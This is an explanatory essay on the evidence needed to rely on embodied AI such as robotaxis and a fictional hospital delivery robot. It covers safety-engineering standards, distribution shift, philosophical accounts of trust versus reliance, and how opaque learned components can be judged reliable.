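# What Evidence Justifies Relying on Robots, Self-Driving Cars and Other Embodied AI

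## Embodied AI and why relying on it needs evidence

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid. Much of its software comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a model to fit examples and nobody writes the behaviour out as rules. A wrong answer on a screen leaves the reader a chance to notice it, while a wrong steering command may hurt someone first. People who ride in these machines, run them, license them or merely walk past them therefore have to settle when to rely on them, which means planning or acting on the supposition that the machine will perform as expected. (Philosophers usually keep the word "trust" for reliance with some further attitude added.)

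Many people already rely on robots and self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Pavement robots deliver food in three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side, according to *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (CBS News, 2026). Humanoids are at an earlier stage. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes the June launch of a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes in workplaces.

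### One pass through the loop

An embodied system senses, chooses an action, moves, and then senses a world that the movement has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the systems it covers by this closed loop through physical hardware.

Our example is a fictional hospital delivery robot, a waist-high cabinet on wheels that carries blood samples and medicines between the wards and the laboratory. Real hospitals use similar robots. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes robots from Relay Robotics that carry specimens, medications and equipment at HCA Florida JFK Hospital. It also describes other robots that carry specimens at Hancock Health in Indiana, where one medical assistant used to make 10 to 15 such trips a day on foot.

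The robot's camera photographs the corridor several times a second. A neural network trained on labelled photographs marks the people in each picture and estimates how far away they are. Hand-written code then works out where they are heading and picks a course and speed, which a motor controller converts into torque at the wheels. As the robot moves, the camera's view changes, and people in the corridor may or may not step aside. Only the person detector is learned, but every later step depends on it. If it misses a man who has bent down to tie his shoe, the planning code can work correctly and still send the robot into him.

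The same command can have different physical effects. A robot at speed *v*, with a delay *t* between image and brakes and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the cabinet travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it stops in 1.32 metres. If it is full of saline bags and can brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs 1.63 metres. When somebody steps out 1.5 metres ahead, only the lighter cabinet can stop in time, although the software issues the same command in both cases. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap, and concludes that nobody can judge a command admissible from the command alone.

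A robotaxi runs the same loop, but more of it is learned. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) says that autonomous systems now use learned representations for perception, prediction and decision making. Roughly, these mean finding a cyclist, guessing where the cyclist will go, and choosing how to respond. Engineers can train these parts separately and join them with written code. They can also train a single network "end to end", from raw sensor data to steering commands, with no separate lane detector or path planner.

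A vision-language-action model applies the end-to-end approach to robots in general. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three modules. The perception module encodes the images, the words and the robot's readings of its own body, such as the position, speed and torque of each joint and the opening of the gripper. The "brain" module, now usually a large model pretrained on images and text from the internet, combines these and works out what the robot should do. The action module turns that into commands. Some models divide each range of motion into bins and predict the next bin much as a chatbot predicts the next word, while others generate a smooth stretch of movement all at once. Conventional controllers underneath can still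 cap speed and force, but the model need not contain a separate person detector that an engineer could remove and examine.

### Hazard, harm and risk in a hospital corridor

ISO's general international standard, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines the established terms that machinery engineers use for danger. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, such as a visitor's broken ankle. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the cabinet's moving mass. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare collision that knocks over a patient with a new hip may be a greater risk than a weekly bump on the shin.

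Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and ISO uses the term at two points. The first is after the designer has acted, for example by rounding corners, lowering the top speed and adding a bumper that cuts the motor. The second is after everyone has acted, including the organisation that uses the machine, which can train staff, supervise, or keep the robot off certain wards. The hospital receives a robot with the risk the designer has left and has to reduce that risk to a level it can accept.

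The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the delivery robot, these might be the corridors and lifts of the main building, with lights on, dry floors, loads up to 40 kilograms and speeds up to 1.2 metres per second. If the night staff dim the corridor lights, the robot has left its stated domain, and the hospital can tell. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. It can occur even when every stated condition holds. For example, if the developers photographed mostly upright adults, the training data might include nothing like a child in a costume sitting on the floor of the children's ward.

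### Why checking against a specification falls short

Safety engineers already had a method for justifying reliance on software. For road vehicles, it is set out in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the standard in relation to machine learning. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much rigour each one demands, set safety goals, and refine those goals into more detailed requirements until every component has a written specification. They then check each component, and then each assembly, against its requirements. This lets them trace any piece of code to the hazard it guards against. The method suits the robot's bumper well. "When the bumper switch closes, cut motor power within 50 milliseconds" is a complete requirement, which a reviewer can check by reading the code and a tester can check by pressing the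 bumper.

Nobody can write the equivalent sentence for the person detector. Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", and point to evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this kind, so examples have to supply the rest. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adds that engineers turned to machine learning because of this difficulty. The training set serves as the specification, and it is necessarily incomplete. A model that fits it is correct on the examples, within the limits of the learning method, but that doesn't show whether it will detect the child in the costume.

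Some of the old method still applies. "Detect people" can be a top-level requirement that addresses a hazard, and engineers can specify what the training data must contain. They can also write partial rules. Salay and colleagues, for example, suggest that a system could discard any supposed pedestrian over nine feet tall. Such a rule removes false alarms but does little to stop the system from missing a real person, which is the error that hurts people.

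The gap has not closed since. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it a persistent "specification bottleneck", because requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated expectations. It proposes that large AI models draft specifications for formal checks and human reviewers to vet, but this is still a research programme, not yet a tool. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from the lack of specifications for perception. Widely used vision networks come with no stated limit on their errors, so a controller that is safe given perfect perception may be unsafe when it relies on one of these networks.

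A second difficulty is that a neural network's code reveals very little about its behaviour, which depends on numbers set during training. ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to single components. Salay and colleagues assessed whether those 34 still make sense for a learned component. Tests that treat the component as a closed box still apply, as does deliberate fault injection, such as breaking links in the network. A line-by-line walk-through needs adapting, and a rule against reusing variable names is meaningless. Reviewers can therefore still use most of their tests but lose much of their ability to inspect the software, and the tests estimate an error rate, whereas the old method aimed at correctness.

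The environment adds to this because it is open. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes road scenarios as a long tail: a few very common ones, a great many rare ones, and some that are new because the world keeps changing. Hospital corridors are more predictable, but rare situations occur there too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that even correct performance 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. A robot that passes 500 people a day and correctly registers 99% of them gets five wrong daily. Most of those five will step aside, but safety then depends partly on patients being able to move out of the way.

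Finally, the system in use may not be the one that engineers tested. When conventional software is repaired, a reviewer can identify the changed lines. Salay and colleagues warn that retraining a network can rearrange its internal structure arbitrarily, even after a slight change to the training set, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The area where the system operates can also change. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced rides to San Antonio's airport on 14 October 2026. Later that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company had added this territory within a week. Evidence from the old streets applies to the new ones only to the extent that the two are alike in relevant ways, and someone has to demonstrate that similarity.

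For such reasons, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) concludes that nobody can certify these systems under regimes that require engineers to specify and verify behaviour and operating context completely beforehand. That was a fair description of those regimes, but regulators have since begun to ask for other evidence. According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation on automated driving requires performance at least equal to a competent human driver's, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, gather the evidence into a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and continue monitoring after launch. These requirements replace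 complete specification with several imperfect kinds of evidence, and the difficulty is judging how much each kind can show about safety.

Design choices also affect how much of a system an assessor can inspect. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end learning in cars because it removes the separate components that the standard's checks apply to. Robotics has moved towards end-to-end learning with vision-language-action models, because one large model can handle far more varied tasks than a hand-built chain of components. Assessors can inspect fewer separate parts of such a robot, so they have to rely more on tests of the whole machine and on independent limits on what it can do.

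### When stopping is dangerous

With older machines, the usual response to uncertainty was to cut the power or hand control to a person. Stopping is usually right for the delivery robot, but not when it would block a doorway that a resuscitation team needs to get through, or when an unsteady patient is using the robot as a walking frame. The robot wasn't designed to support patients, but using it this way is what ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, because it results from readily predictable human behaviour.

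Other robots cannot be safely switched off. A two-legged humanoid stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, so without power it falls, possibly onto someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also gives the examples of a platform carrying a person and a robot holding something hot or fragile. These robots should instead enter a minimum-risk condition, a state that limits further harm once normal operation is no longer justified. To reach it, a robot may have to back away under control, reduce the force it is applying, or set down its load.

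The evidence therefore also has to cover what a robot does after something fails. A tester can check an emergency stop by pressing it. But if something fails when a robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed, the robot needs enough power, enough working joints and a good enough estimate of where the patient is to lower them again. Lowering the patient is itself a skilled action, and testing an undamaged robot provides little evidence of how well a damaged one can do it. Rueß notes that conventional safety engineering usually relies on a human being available to take over, as aircraft autopilots do, but that embodied systems increasingly lack one.

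### Who has to decide, and what they need to know

An authority permits the sale of a robot, a hospital leases it, a nurse puts a sample in its drawer, and a visitor meets it at a corner. All four rely on the same machine, but a single safety figure would not meet all their needs.

The nurse, as the user, has to decide whether to rely on the robot for this sample now. A clear sign that it is working normally and that her ward is within its domain helps her more than its average record across a hundred hospitals. She also needs to know what it cannot do, because a long run of good service can mislead her. Salay and colleagues describe drivers who stop monitoring automated steering because they think it is smarter than it is. ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunction, but this kind of misplaced trust can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions, so Salay and colleagues recommend a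 broader definition.

The operator, here the hospital, is deciding whether to rely on the robot for months in a particular building. The manufacturer tested it somewhere else, with different lifts, floors and patients. The hospital therefore needs evidence about its own site and configuration, an account of the risk that the designer left for it to manage, and notice of every update that could make earlier tests out of date. If it plans for staff to step in when the robot goes wrong, it also needs reason to believe they can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that human intervention protects little when the people in charge lack the information, time or authority to act.

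A regulator decides whether to permit systems that will operate in places and among people it will never see. It also has to compare manufacturers who would each prefer to choose their own measure of success. It needs evidence that outsiders can check, a benchmark such as the competent human driver, and reports on how the systems perform in use, which could lead it to withdraw permission.

The bystander has the least information. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a proposed law on machinery, define an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, whether or not they have any dealings with the machine. The visitor at the corner hasn't read a manual or agreed to anything. She sees the robot slow down and steps across. The operator and the regulator must have asked on her behalf for everything else she would need to know, and that evidence has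 to cover people like her. Children, wheelchair users and patients who have fallen to the floor appear less often in most training data than upright adults, and a good average over everyone in the corridor can hide a poor record with these groups.

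## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness, and whether a machine can be trusted

A visitor who crosses a corridor in front of a slowing robot relies on it not to hit her. She might also say she trusts it, since the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. Philosophers separate them because a friend who breaks a promise seems to betray you in a way that a broken lift does not. Whether a robot could betray anyone is partly a dispute about words, but the answer also affects what an injured visitor may demand, and from whom.

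### Reliance plus an extra factor

Richard Holton points out that you can rely on something happening without believing that it will. A nurse can rely on a robot to deliver a sample while half expecting to have to fetch it back from the drawer. Trust adds to reliance what Katherine Hawley calls "some extra factor", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

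Much of the later debate starts from a test in Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People you trust can betray you, or at least let you down, while people you merely rely on can only disappoint you. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Baier also noted that reliance can outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

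The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while suspecting that the teenager will misuse it, hoping that the gesture will teach responsibility. That looks like trust, but the teenager would hardly betray them by denting the bumper. The test works well in ordinary cases, and Hawley (2016) applies it to objects in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*. She trusts her friend to turn up for coffee, and relies on the coffee to keep her awake. She would be confused to resent the coffee when it fails, though she might reasonably resent a barista who gave her decaf by mistake. On the face of it, the delivery robot is like the coffee, and the people who built and bought it are like the barista.

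### Interest, goodwill or commitment

Russell Hardin argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the trusted person's self-interest. On his view, you trust people when you can reasonably expect them to count your interests among their own because they want to keep their relationship with you. A robot supplier that hopes for another contract next year has this kind of reason to look after a hospital now. The two parties don't have to like each other, which makes the view plausible for business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample, a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. He serves most of their interests to keep the relationship, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why, so Hardin seems to have described a kind of reliability rather than trustworthiness.

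Baier's own answer was that to trust someone is to depend on their good will towards you. Karen Jones, in her early work, added that the trusted person must also be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on your good will to get your money but doesn't trust you. Jones's addition does not obviously exclude this case, since the trickster may be counting on that response too. Jones later gave up the theory for a different reason. She argued that good will becomes "a meaningless catchall" if it covers any decent motive, but leaves out too many cases of trust if it means friendly feeling.

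Hawley dropped motives from her account of trust. You trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it, whatever their reasons. Her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You rely on the leftovers, but you have no complaint if there are none. You may have a complaint if the two of you regularly eat together and have talked over tomorrow's menu.

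Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley is the case of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The naval rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore this commitment and felt betrayed when they kept it.

### The argument that trusting a machine is a category mistake

No account has won, and some philosophers have concluded that trust comes in several forms. But Hardin, Baier and Hawley all look for something in the trusted party that a robot appears to lack, and this supports a short argument:

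1. To trust something, and not merely rely on it, you must expect it to act from certain motives or to honour a commitment.
2. Machines have no motives and no commitments.
3. Therefore anyone who trusts a machine makes a category mistake. We can rely on machines, but we cannot trust them.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version of this as the typical argument against trust in AI. The argument is attractive because people can use it without first settling which theory of trust is right.

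The claim that trust requires motives or commitments comes from cases between people. Ferrario replies that applying it to machines is a choice that needs defending, and that the lack of an agreed definition of trust even between people makes this harder. Some theories also allow trust without motives or commitments. On what Jones calls risk-assessment views, we trust whenever we judge the risk of relying to be low. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that things will turn out as hoped, from affective trust, in which we expect people to do what we rely on them to do because they ought to. A nurse can trust the robot in the risk-assessment or predictive sense, but this does little to counter the argument, because nobody denied that she could rely on the robot and predict what it will do. The premise holds for the kind of trust that leaves room for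 betrayal, and defenders of the argument can restrict it to that.

The claim that machines have no motives or commitments is less obvious for a humanoid with a language model inside than for the delivery cabinet. The humanoid might tell an unsteady patient that it won't let her fall, which has the form of a promise. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that such a system isn't a candidate for trust between persons. A trustworthy informant has to present what he or she believes to be true, and Pritchard holds that generative AI cannot believe its own output because it does not understand it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. The argument depends on the claim that generative AI lacks understanding, which Pritchard acknowledges some researchers dispute.

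*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) offers a reason that does not depend on belief: trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, and this requires the trusted party to be able to respond to being trusted. Narrow AI systems cannot do that. Suppose engineers fit the cabinet with a sensor that detects a patient leaning on it and slows the wheels. The cabinet then responds to her weight, but it was the engineers who responded to the fact that patients would count on it.

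Neither reason rules out every possible machine. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which allows for trust in artificial ones, and *(E)-Trust and Its Function* limits its claim to narrow AI. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* goes further and looks for a way to engineer commitments into artificial systems. The argument therefore shows at most that people are mistaken to trust, in the full sense, the robots now in hospitals and on streets.

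### Expecting a machine to do what it is for

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, uses ordinary experience to attack the argument. People get angry at cars that won't start. If they had only predicted that the car would probably start, a failure ought to leave them puzzled or curious instead. Having something at stake doesn't explain the anger either, since it makes no sense to be angry at a coin for landing tails, even if we bet on heads. Nickel concludes that we often think we are entitled to an artefact's performance, in the sense that it is "supposed to" work. To trust a machine is to hold that its performance is worth relying on and that we are entitled to rely on it.

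On this account, people can trust machines in a way that goes beyond prediction, but Nickel has to give up Baier's test, since the failed car warrants frustration rather than a sense of betrayal. He also says he aims to show that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. A defender of the category-mistake argument can therefore agree that people feel this way about robots and still think they would do better not to.

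Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to say what would make the expectation correct. They think a thing is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Its design function comes from what the designer intended. Its etiological function comes from its history. For example, knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, which benefited people, and that helps explain why there are still knives. When the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp use this to explain what is wrong with a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. The system does everything its designer planned, so it would count as fully trustworthy if its obligations came from its design. But such systems persist because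 they find tumours, so this one fails to meet its obligations.

A delivery robot designed to detect only standing adults would fail in the same way. The account is harder to apply to a new kind of machine. A humanoid that lifts patients has no history of success, so for now it can be judged only against its designer's intentions, and the problem of bad design comes back. A robot's history may also reflect the interests of its buyers rather than those of bystanders. If hospitals keep buying a robot because it saves on wages, and tolerate its bumping into visitors, its function might include no obligation towards visitors. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be safe insofar as safety is part of functioning properly in this sense, which gives bystanders only a weak guarantee.

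### Trusting the people behind the machine

Another reply is that a machine is a poor object of trust, and that the people behind it are a better one. On this view, when I trust a bridge, I really trust the people who built it and those who maintain it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this the reductive account. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* likewise recommends placing trust in those we can hold responsible.

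Nickel thinks that trust in a machine can't be reduced to trust in the people responsible for it. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. No Honda employee makes it fire, so he can't be relying on the employees for that, or trusting them for it. He is right, but this shows only that the thing we rely on can be different from the people we trust. A nurse relies on a robot's brakes to close, and she can trust the supplier's engineers to have tested the brakes and the hospital's managers to have read the results. The difference is greater when the robot has learned components, because no engineer chose what it would do when it met a particular child. Engineers can still commit to testing the robot with children, monitoring its record, and withdrawing it if it starts to do badly.

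If "the people" means a company, we may only be able to rely on it, not trust it. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If Hawley was right, trust belongs with the individuals who sign off the supplier's tests, not with the firm. This matters less for redress, since a firm can investigate an accident and pay for it whether or not it is the kind of thing we can trust.

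### Whether communicating reliability is enough

Many policies tell developers to build "trustworthy AI". In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that if this means morally trustworthy AI, it is wrong because it promotes trust in something that cannot be trustworthy and encourages people to treat software as a person. They argue that it is also unnecessary, because users need to rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and information about its reliability lets them do that. Trust between people is most useful when such information is missing. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time, without knowing how skilled they are, because you know they will take care. Developers can test a trained system on examples with known answers, so users don't need trust to make up for missing information. Even if a machine had a good character,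 users couldn't infer from it whether the machine's latest prediction was correct.

Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, worries about the same confusion and expects people to think of AIs as friends when they are really services. A humanoid with a kind voice at a bedside makes that mistake easy. Another advantage of talking about reliability is that too much checking can spoil trust between people, but logging every stop a robot makes does not wrong the robot. The moral objection does not apply to Simion and Kelp's account, however, because their trustworthy machine needs no will or character. All that remains of the objection is the complaint that calling a machine trustworthy will mislead people.

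The claim that reliability information is enough runs into trouble in the corridor. One score that Dorsch and Deroy mention is F1, which combines precision (the share of the robot's detections that really are people) and recall (the share of real people that it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with precision 0.99 and recall 0.85 has an F1 score of 0.91, and so does one with precision 0.85 and recall 0.99. A robot with the first detector misses 15 people in every 100. A robot with the second misses only one, but it brakes more often for things that aren't people, such as shadows. Someone has to decide to show the hospital the recall figure, and for which groups of patients. Dorsch and Deroy also limit their case to systems trained on data with known right answers, whereas a robot that accepts any spoken instruction will get requests for which nobody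 has measured a score. The visitor at the corner sees no score. Where scores are missing, she and the nurse depend on the people who chose the measures, ran the tests and acted on the results. Dorsch and Deroy's case against trusting machines gives no reason to stop trusting those people, or to stop asking whether they deserve trust.

### Good evidence and good luck

The distinction between justified and well-grounded trust is useful even to those who think that machines only deserve reliance. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is in fact trustworthy. For a robot, we can read "trustworthy" as "reliable at the task in question". A hospital can then be in any of four positions, because its reliance on a robot can be justified, well-grounded, both or neither.

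| | The robot is reliable | The robot is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The hospital has good evidence** | Justified and well-grounded. Trials on its own wards went well, and the robot performs as they suggested. | Justified but not well-grounded. The trials went well, but the supplier, which had promised notice of updates, has silently installed a faulty one. |
| **The hospital has no good evidence** | Well-grounded but not justified. A manager bought the robot after watching a promotional video, and it happens to be good. | Neither. The manager bought it after the same video, and it is bad. |

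The hospital with the silent update is in a similar position to the patients of Zholia Alemi, whose case Durán and Pozzi describe. Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients would have stopped trusting her had they known, but most people in their place would have trusted her too. The hospital likewise cannot tell from what it already knows that its robot no longer works, and can find out only by gathering more evidence.

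The lucky manager raises a question that Nickel takes from Plato. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who can justify it, so what does the justification add? Plato answered that it makes the belief more stable. Without a justification, a manager who hears that the robot has hit a trolley can't tell a freak event from a sign of worse to come, and he may scrap a good machine or keep a bad one. Nickel concludes that designers owe the users of a technology sound evidence as well as a good product. He suggests two kinds that non-experts can follow. One is evidence that the designer will face an effective penalty for failure, and the other is evidence that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the product. Both kinds are indirect, since they show that somebody had a motive to get the robot right, and they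 are only as good as the inspections behind them.

A robot's safety record alone doesn't settle which column of the table it belongs in. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump, and denies that it is trustworthy because it could easily have stayed shut. Similarly, a robot that has hit nobody only because the staff have learned to jump out of its way belongs in the right-hand column.

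### Who owes an answer when a robot fails

Suppose that the robot knocks a patient over and she breaks her hip. She wants to know why it happened, and she wants somebody to pay for her care. The robot may have a log of the collision, and one that can speak could produce an apology, but it has no money and cannot be held responsible. All sides of the dispute about trust would therefore tell her to seek an explanation and payment from people, but they disagree about what her claim is based on.

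If trust applies only to people, she has to show that someone broke a commitment or took too little care, so the evidence each manager had matters a great deal. The manager who bought the robot after seeing a video has to answer for that decision, and would have to even if the robot had worked well. The manager who ran proper trials can explain the decision and point to the supplier's unannounced update.

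The hard case is one in which everybody behaved well. The supplier tested the robot thoroughly and the hospital ran its trials, but the robot's learned detector missed a woman for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Nobody broke a commitment to her, so she can only call it bad luck. On the accounts of Nickel and of Simion and Kelp, she can at least say that the robot failed to do what it ought to have done. In Nickel's view, a failed entitlement can help justify a further claim, such as compensation from the manufacturer, but it isn't the same as that claim. That leaves open who should bear the cost when a machine fails and nobody is at fault.

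The supplier and the hospital can settle this in advance by committing to investigate every injury, tell the injured person what they found, and pay whether or not anyone was at fault. On Hawley's account, this commitment also protects people outside the agreement, because someone can trust in a commitment that was made to someone else. A mother can trust her daughter's friend to keep a promise made to the daughter, such as a promise to bring her home from a party. In the same way, the visitor at the corner, who has signed nothing, can trust the hospital's managers to keep their word about the robot. If they break it, she has grounds for complaint beyond being disappointed.

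## What justifies believing that an opaque system is reliable

Hospital managers can keep their promises about a robot only if they know how well it works. When part of the robot is learned, they must find this out without being able to follow how it reaches its answers. Philosophers call this problem epistemic opacity. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

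Opacity in this sense depends on who is trying to understand the system. The hospital's lift is opaque to most of its riders but much less so to the engineer who services it. The robot's person detector is opaque even to its developers. They can read every number inside the trained network, but as Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, nobody can interpret those numbers in a way that shows how the parts of the network contribute to its output. Durán and Pozzi add that nobody could halt a deep network partway through a calculation and give a full account of its state.

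### Looking inside or judging by results

One response is to demand transparency. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defines this, roughly, as the view that you are justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and you have reason to think that this account is true. People want different things from such an account. A hospital choosing a robot might ask how the algorithm works as a whole, a programmer might ask how the code implements it, and an accident investigator would ask what happened in one particular run, with a particular image and particular hardware. Kathleen Creel treats these as separate forms of transparency, and a supplier may be able to offer one without the others.

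The main alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed for computer simulations and Durán later extended to machine learning. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the computational version:

If a reliable computational process leads a person to believe a claim at a given time, that person is justified in believing it at that time.

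Here S is a person, p is a claim based on the system's output, such as "there is nobody in the doorway", and m is the process that produced the output. S does not need to know how m works. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

Taken alone, the formula doesn't require S to know that m is reliable either. It would therefore cover beliefs based on a good robot that a manager bought after watching a promotional video. "Justified" in this sense is close to what the previous section called "well-grounded". Durán and Formanek therefore also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

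- Verification and validation. Engineers check that they built the software as intended and that its outputs match the world, for example by comparing the detector's marks with a hand count of people in the corridor.
- Robustness analysis. They vary the inputs and assumptions to see whether the results hold up, perhaps by dimming the lights or smearing the lens.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. This covers the methods behind a system as well as the system itself. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose inadequately tested software gave patients overdoses.
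- Expert knowledge. Programmers choose the data and settings, but a nurse who knows where patients tend to fall also has expertise that matters.

A face classifier from 2016 is a problem for both views. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to identify criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But Durán denies that these results justify believing that a particular man is a criminal. Tracing the network's classification to the curve of his mouth doesn't justify the belief either, because that shows only how the network reached its classification.

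Computational reliabilism can reject the classifier only if reliability requires more than accuracy on a test set. Durán adds that a system should fit with established knowledge, in this case about law and the social causes of crime. A simpler reply is that the network sorted those photographs well, but nobody had shown that it could sort people in general. The hospital should likewise ask who was in the pictures used to benchmark a detector and who decided what counted as a correct answer.

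Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which a handful of available indicators has too much influence on the judgment of whether a system is reliable. If a hospital has only the supplier's score and six months of operation without incident, both will seem more informative than they are.

### Whether past success is enough

*Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron 2025) argues that we can trust an AI system, in any sense appropriate for AI, without being able to explain it. Baron accepts that trusting in someone's goodwill requires some understanding of why they act, but he thinks this kind of trust is out of place with AI. On the radio programme Philosopher's Zone (*AI, reliability and trust*, 2025), he imagined finding an alien device that recommends recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but if it keeps recommending dishes you like, it seems reasonable to go on using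 it. An explanation would make relying on it easier but isn't required.

*AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) reports that Ning Fan disagrees with Baron and holds that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. On Robertson's account, Baron claims that we can trust unexplainable systems given "a sound inductive basis", so much depends on what makes the basis sound. The recipe device is an easy case because you taste every dish, a bad one spoils only one dinner, and your preferences change slowly. A hospital robot is harder to judge because it may pass thousands of people without anyone checking what its detector registered, and the next ward may be unlike the last.

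Duede argues that success rates alone, or "brute inductive" considerations, cannot justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable:

1. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data.
2. Training can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but behave differently in use.
3. In many domains, unusual cases are common taken together, and a test set includes only some of them.
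4. Because the model is opaque, nobody can tell from inspecting it which unusual cases it will get wrong.

Suppose two detectors each find 99% of the people in a set of test photographs, but one relies on the outline of the whole body and the other mostly on legs. Despite their equal scores, only the first still works on a hospital ward where wheelchair users have blankets over their knees.

This is a practical form of the problem of induction, which *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) describes as the problem that past observations may not predict future events. The general problem also applies to the robot's brakes. But engineers understand brakes well enough to know that they should test them on wet floors and with worn pads, whereas they have no comparable list of conditions to test for the detector.

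Even a familiar kind of distribution shift can greatly change an error rate. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people who are standing and 30% of people on the floor. If one person in a hundred in the test was on the floor, the overall miss rate was 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.3%. On a children's ward where one person in five is on the floor, the same detector's miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. The hospital can predict this difference only if the testers recorded posture, and nobody may have thought to record the factor that matters on its wards.

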